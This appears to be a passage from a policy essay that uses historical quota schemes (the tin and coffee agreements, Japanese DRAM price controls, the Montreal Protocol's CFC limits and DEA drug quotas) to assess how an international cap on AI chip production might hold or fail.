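The International Tin Agreement lasted from 1956 to 1985 and included governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries. Members set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. When the price neared the floor, a manager bought tin for a common stockpile. The council that ran the agreement could also declare a "control period" and set the total tonnage that members could export (*International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*).

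In the early 1980s the International Tin Council cut permitted exports by almost 40%. Smugglers moved tin out of Southeast Asia through Singapore, and Brazil, which had not joined, more than tripled its output between 1980 and 1985. The United States, which had left the agreement in 1982, was selling tin from its strategic reserve. High prices also encouraged drinks companies to switch to aluminium cans. The council's buffer stock manager kept buying tin with borrowed money, using the tin as security, so the scheme could survive only while the price stayed up.

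On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council announced that it couldn't pay its debts, and it defaulted on almost £900 million, according to *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986). The price of tin fell from about £8,900 a tonne to £5,500. Member governments denied liability but eventually settled for £182.5 million. Producers later tried to limit supply without the consuming countries, but Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* found that sales from Brazil and China undid much of the effect.

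A chip cap would not need to support a price, so it could not go bankrupt in this way. The more relevant failure is that members made room for Brazil by cutting their own exports.

The International Coffee Agreement had better enforcement because importing countries did much of the checking. From 1963 the agreement set quotas on exporters' sales to member countries, whose customs officers could turn away coffee without a valid certificate of origin. Quotas were in force for roughly 16 of the 26 years to 1989, despite the agreement having about 50 exporting members in the 1980s, far more than the tin agreement. The United States took part largely because it feared that poor coffee farmers in Latin America would turn to communism.

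The coffee quotas didn't cover sales to countries outside the agreement, such as those in Eastern Europe. Exporters sold surplus coffee there at discounts of up to half, and some of it ended up in member countries. American buyers also wanted more mild arabica than the quotas allowed, but Brazil refused to give up any of its roughly 30% share. As the Cold War faded, the US government had less reason to support the arrangement. Members suspended the quotas in July 1989, and the price nearly halved by the autumn. The drop is good evidence that the quotas had been restricting supply.

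Members of the coffee agreement suspended its quotas when prices were high, as they did in 1986 after a drought in Brazil. A safety cap on AI chips could not work this way, because it would have to hold when prices were highest.

### Memory chips

The nearest precedent in the chip industry began as a dispute over cheap exports. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, and American rivals accused them of selling it below cost. In September 1986 Japan agreed to stop below-cost sales in the United States and other countries. American officials calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company based on its costs, and Japan's trade ministry, MITI, monitored export prices.

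The US government complained that cheap chips were still reaching buyers through other countries. In early 1987 MITI asked companies to cut output of 256-kilobit DRAM, then the main product, by 10% or more. MITI had no formal quota law for this, but companies that depended on its goodwill and export approvals had reason to comply. The United States still imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods that April.

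Memory prices rose sharply in 1988, and some spot prices more than doubled. MITI's guidance was partly responsible, but computer sales were also booming and factories were struggling to produce the next generation of chips. American computer makers paid more, while Japanese chipmakers and Samsung earned large profits. Samsung had been losing money on memory and now had the cash to expand. The governments dropped the minimum prices in 1991, and Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Samsung might have succeeded without the high prices, since it had been investing heavily for years.

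The European Community also challenged the arrangement under GATT, the world trade agreement, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices was an illegal restriction on exports. Trade law treats limits on production differently and has exceptions for national security. But a country that enforced its chip quota through export licences, as Taiwan most easily could, might face a similar complaint from a country outside the quota agreement.

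### CFCs

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required a 50% cut in CFCs, but governments soon changed this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Each country has a limit on production and another on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The limits weight each chemical by how much it damages ozone, and a cap on AI chips could similarly weight each chip by its computing power.

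Countries had strong reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members from 1990 or sell to them from 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that has approved more than $4 billion. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories over a decade. China accepted a production quota that fell each year, and the World Bank arranged checks on the plants before passing on the money.

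That is an encouraging precedent for Chinese participation in a production limit, though the amounts involved equal only about one day of TSMC's profit in 2025. China also had no military or economic race to win with CFCs.

CFC smuggling followed the first phase-out deadlines. In the mid-1990s, an estimated 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year were smuggled into the United States. American car owners wanted CFCs for their air conditioners, and a tax of $5.35 a pound on legal supplies in 1995 made smuggling more profitable. Much of the illegal gas came from Russia, where factories were still producing it. Ten donor countries paid to help close those factories, and Russian production stopped in 2000.

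Members of the protocol can also detect secret production by sampling the air, which would not work for undeclared AI chips. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though declared production was close to zero. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

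World production of CFCs has fallen by over 98%. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemical companies had replacements to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, could give up CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business.

### Prescription stimulants

Each year the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a production quota for drugs such as amphetamine and oxycodone, based on estimates of medical and research needs, exports and reserves. It gives each manufacturer a share, and manufacturers report what they make, sell and store. The scheme shows how a regulator can divide a total among private companies, but because it is national, it provides little evidence about whether countries would keep an agreement.

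In October 2022 American officials declared a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Prescriptions had risen during the pandemic, and a large manufacturer had production delays. Patients and some companies blamed the DEA's production quotas. The DEA replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022 and could have made roughly a billion more doses.

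The DEA's figure shows that the national total did not limit production, but individual companies' quotas may have. One company can run out of its allowance while another leaves its own unused. The manufacturer Ascent had to stop production after DEA inspectors found problems with its records, and other manufacturers did not fully replace its output. For AI chips, this is an argument for letting companies trade quotas or for reassigning unused ones during the year.

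Drug quotas can also fail because they are based on expected demand, so they rise when demand does. During the opioid epidemic, the DEA more than quadrupled the oxycodone quota between 2002 and 2013, as doctors prescribed more and overdose deaths rose. If governments modeled the chip cap on drug quotas, they would set it according to what companies said they needed for approved uses, and it would restrain production very little.

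### What made quotas last

Economists have mostly studied private cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices or output. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cartels last about five years on average, but that many collapse within a year and others last a decade or more. Cheating ends some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust to changing conditions are bigger problems. Tin, DRAM and the recent split in OPEC fit that finding well.

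Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, estimated which factors made a sample of international cartels more likely to break up. About 79% of the cartels exchanged sales information to catch cheats. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may be a sign that a cartel is already failing rather than a cause of its collapse, since members retaliate only when they suspect cheating. Still, the results suggest that a chip agreement should have a routine way to settle small quota overruns.

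Unlike a government cap, private cartels are usually illegal, so prosecutors end many of them, and researchers mostly learn about the ones that were caught. A government can also license factories and punish cheats in court, which a secret cartel can't do.

The table compares the six cases with a cap on AI chips.

| Case | Aim | Main producers | Can others see output? | Do buyers' governments help? | Outside suppliers | Substitutes | Result |
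|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | price | a dozen states, later over 20 | fairly well | no | many | slow to develop | quotas survive, often broken |
| Tin | price | six exporting members by 1982 | legal exports only | yes, but the US left | Brazil, China | aluminium, plastic | default in 1985 |
| Coffee | price | about 50 states | yes, at customs | yes, until 1989 | few | few | quotas ended in 1989 |
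| DRAM | price | a few Japanese companies | yes | the US demanded it | South Korea | newer chips | high prices, new rivals |
| CFCs | safety | about 20 companies | yes, even secret output | yes | few, because of trade bans | good | output down over 98% |
| Stimulants | safety | licensed companies | yes | one government | illegal makers | other medicines | legal output limited, shortages |
| AI chips | safety | TSMC and three HBM makers | well, if inspectors get in | yes, if the US joins | China, if it stays out | better chips and algorithms | – |

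Six well-known cases are too few to separate these causes statistically, but they rule out some simple explanations. Having few producers is neither enough to make quotas hold nor necessary, since tin had few and its quotas failed, while coffee had about 50 and kept its quotas for years. Good information is not enough either, because OPEC's members know fairly accurately who is cheating but usually can't do much about it.

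Supply from countries outside the agreement is the factor most clearly linked to failure. Brazil undermined the tin agreement, and South Korea gained from the DRAM cuts. OPEC lost sales to producers such as Britain, Norway and Mexico when it kept prices high in the early 1980s. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because its trade bans led nearly every country to join.

Buyers' governments also helped quotas hold by checking coffee imports and blocking trade in CFCs with non-members. But they can withdraw that help, as the United States did when it left the tin agreement and later stopped supporting coffee quotas.

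Whether substitutes help or hurt a quota depends on the quota's aim. Aluminium cans hurt tin producers, who wanted to keep selling tin, while replacements for CFCs helped the ozone treaty because governments wanted people to stop using CFCs. The treaty's safety aim also let governments tighten the limits as prices rose, when a producers' cartel would usually have been tempted to sell more. But a safety aim alone doesn't keep output low, as the DEA's oxycodone quotas show.

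### How well AI chips fit these conditions

AI chips have fewer essential producers than any of the six goods had, and their buyers are just as concentrated. If the United States joined, the largest buyers' own government would help enforce the cap, an advantage OPEC has never had. Inspectors could compare records of memory, packaging and servers. On these points, a chip cap has better prospects than the oil quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite.

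China is the most serious risk to a cap on AI chips. It could expand production outside the agreement, as Brazil did with tin, and its government already wants to expand for reasons of national security. Trade bans like the ozone treaty's would threaten China less, because the United States already denies it the best chips and machines. Offering it legal imports might work better. Such benefits could be tied to inspected results one year at a time, as were payments from the fund that financed China's CFC closures.

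The ozone treaty's success would be harder to repeat with AI chips because they have no good substitute. Nvidia has no safe product that would earn as much as AI accelerators, whereas DuPont had new refrigerants to sell. Nvidia's customers and their shareholders would therefore press for a higher ceiling every year, and this pressure would be more like the demand for oxycodone than the demand for refrigerators.

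Cheating also has different effects under a chip cap than under an oil quota. OPEC can tolerate members that pump 10% too much, because the extra oil lowers the price a little and is then burned. Extra chips keep working for years. If every producer exceeded a steady cap by 10%, the stock of chips would eventually be 10% larger than planned. A cap meant to slow AI could still work in that case. It would be much more dangerous if one government had all the extra chips and used them for a forbidden project.

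### Chips improve every year and crude oil does not

The biggest difference between oil and AI chips is that chips improve quickly. A barrel of oil is about as useful to a refinery today as it was in 1982, so OPEC can leave a quota unchanged for years and still know what it is limiting. A fixed quota on the number of AI chips would have allowed nearly eight times as much computing power after two Nvidia generations.

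The DRAM case was an early example of this. While MITI was asking companies to make fewer 256-kilobit chips, the companies were moving to one-megabit chips, which held four times as much data. Within a few years the 256-kilobit chip no longer mattered much.

Limiting total computing power solves the counting problem, but factories would have to process fewer AI wafers as chips improved. If the computing power from each wafer kept doubling every 2.3 years, factories would have to process about 26% fewer wafers each year to stay under a constant ceiling. After five years, they could process only 22% of the original number. No oil producer has accepted cuts like that, and the UAE left OPEC over a quota that had been rising, though more slowly than its capacity.

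Leaving capacity idle also costs a chipmaker more than an oil producer. An oil producer that pumps less today can sell the oil later, but a chipmaker that leaves a machine idle for a year loses that year's production for good, and the machine is a year closer to being obsolete. Unless higher prices make up for the loss, a chipmaker should be more tempted than an oil producer to exceed its quota.

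A chip agreement would therefore need a way to change its limits without renegotiating the whole agreement. OPEC is slow to change its limits because every member must agree, and MIRI's draft treaty would have the same problem, because either the United States or China could block a decision. The Montreal Protocol is more flexible. Two-thirds of its members, if they include majorities of both rich and poorer countries, can tighten the limits on a listed chemical, and the change then binds all members without a new treaty. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If a chip agreement worked the same way, its original definition of a covered chip would have to be broad enough to include future designs, or each new type of accelerator could remain outside the cap for years. The United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted.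 They might find it easier to agree at the outset on a formula that sets each year's allowance from measured chip performance.
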